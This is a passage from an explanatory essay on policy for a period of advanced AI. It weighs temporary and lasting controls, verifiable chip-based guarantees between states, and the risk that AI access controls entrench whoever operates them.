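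Relations between states can also improve without a change in their weapons. Bostrom notes a technology that rewards a first strike would be much less alarming if rivals regarded each other as Finland and Sweden do. He thinks it would be hard to improve relations that much, but easier than changing the minds of nearly everyone in the apocalyptic residual.

Several independent powers can be a safeguard. One reader of Kokotajlo's post about Buterin's essay objected that Buterin's defences would need a far more multipolar world than *AI 2027* describes, because the allied AI systems in that scenario have no strong rival to build the defences they neglect.

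The world may not have many powers for long. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a belief that the leader of an AI race would eventually be able to neutralise its rivals easily and maintain an "unassailable world order". If so, calculations that assume many powers over centuries would not apply. Rivals who expected this would have a reason to attack before the leader gained that ability, so the most dangerous time might be the years in which one power was pulling ahead. A single power would not guarantee safety. Bostrom warns that a world government would be a single point of failure, and that if a harmful ideology captured it, the world might be unable to recover.

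### Policies for a few years and policies for centuries

A policy for the transition period can be worthwhile even if it is expensive, improvised or impossible to sustain, because the period is temporary, whereas a long-run policy has to keep working under governments that no longer remember why it exists.

| | Transition period | Lasting multipolar world |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on access to AI | Hold an ability back for months or a few years while defences go in | Restrict only techniques that nobody can defend against, and inspect for them permanently |
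| Physical defences | Buy the whole stock quickly | Replace part of it every year and test it regularly |
| Agreements between states | Share equipment and warnings | Verify limits on weapons and AI, and settle disputes |
| Sign of success | Containment by a stated year | An annual risk that keeps falling, with no lapses |

Limits on access to most abilities have to be temporary because, as Toner argues, enforcing them gets harder and more invasive every year. Some narrower controls could last. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make synthetic DNA for everyone, instead of each laboratory owning its own machine. He also suggests background checks for staff in certain laboratories. These checks are most useful while only trained specialists can use a dangerous technique. He thinks that period might last several years.

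Someone has to pay permanently to maintain defences, and a government would have to keep replacing its masks even after 50 years without an attack. Nielsen points out that markets supply too little safety because much of it is a public good, which benefits people whether or not they pay. He suggests taxing AI companies for the harms they cause. Such a tax could fund defences, but it would be hard to set for a catastrophe that has not happened.

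The most ambitious proposal for relations between states is to make their promises about AI verifiable. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses mechanisms built into AI chips that could show other governments how the chips' owners are using them. One type of guarantee would assure states that AI development will not change the balance of power among them. Another would allow the balance to shift but rule out threats to other states' sovereignty, such as undermining their nuclear deterrents. Such guarantees could make a multipolar world more stable, but they would do little to stop an attacker who uses an older model on ordinary computers.

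Both sets of policies include clean air and sequencing, which help during the transition and remain useful against ordinary infections afterwards. AI tools for defence are a less certain investment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that developing them may also speed up attackers, with unpredictable effects on the balance between attack and defence.

### How temporary controls could become permanent

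Controls on dangerous AI give power to whoever operates them. A company that offers its best model only to approved defenders decides who counts as a defender. A government that licenses access can favour its allies and see what its rivals are working on. If the strongest AI also speeds up AI development, a lead of a few months can grow until nobody else can catch up, and by then the people who might have ended the controls may be too weak to do so.

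The operator also usually has the best information about whether the danger has passed. A lack of attacks will not settle the matter, because the operator could say that the controls were working and critics could say that they had never been needed.

A control can therefore reduce the risk of an attack and still do more harm than good. Suppose that it cuts the total risk of the transition from 9.6% to 4.9% but has a 5% chance of leaving one group permanently in charge. If permanent domination were as bad as the catastrophe, that 5% chance would outweigh the 4.7-point reduction, and permanent domination might be worse. A control that gives its operator little power, such as screening DNA orders, is much less likely to lead to permanent domination than universal surveillance or exclusive ownership of the strongest AI.

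Bostrom takes this danger seriously, but he considers building a surveillance system in advance and leaving it mostly unused, because a dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours to respond and such a system takes years to build. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that somebody might abuse it. Requiring several independent bodies to approve each use could make abuse harder. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic.

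His argument from timing applies equally to masks and filters, which also have to be ready before they are needed. They give nobody control over anyone else, so where they work, they are a better use of the calm years. The case for standby surveillance is strongest for threats that no physical defence could stop, but nobody has shown that a biological threat of this kind will arise.

If a government does need temporary controls, it can make them harder to extend by deciding in advance what will end them. A law could make them expire on a fixed date unless the legislature renews them, and let a body that does not operate them decide whether the danger has passed. It could also name a test, such as getting through an ordinary winter with almost no influenza and without closing anything. Officials would find that result harder to dispute than a general promise to lift the controls when it is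 safe.
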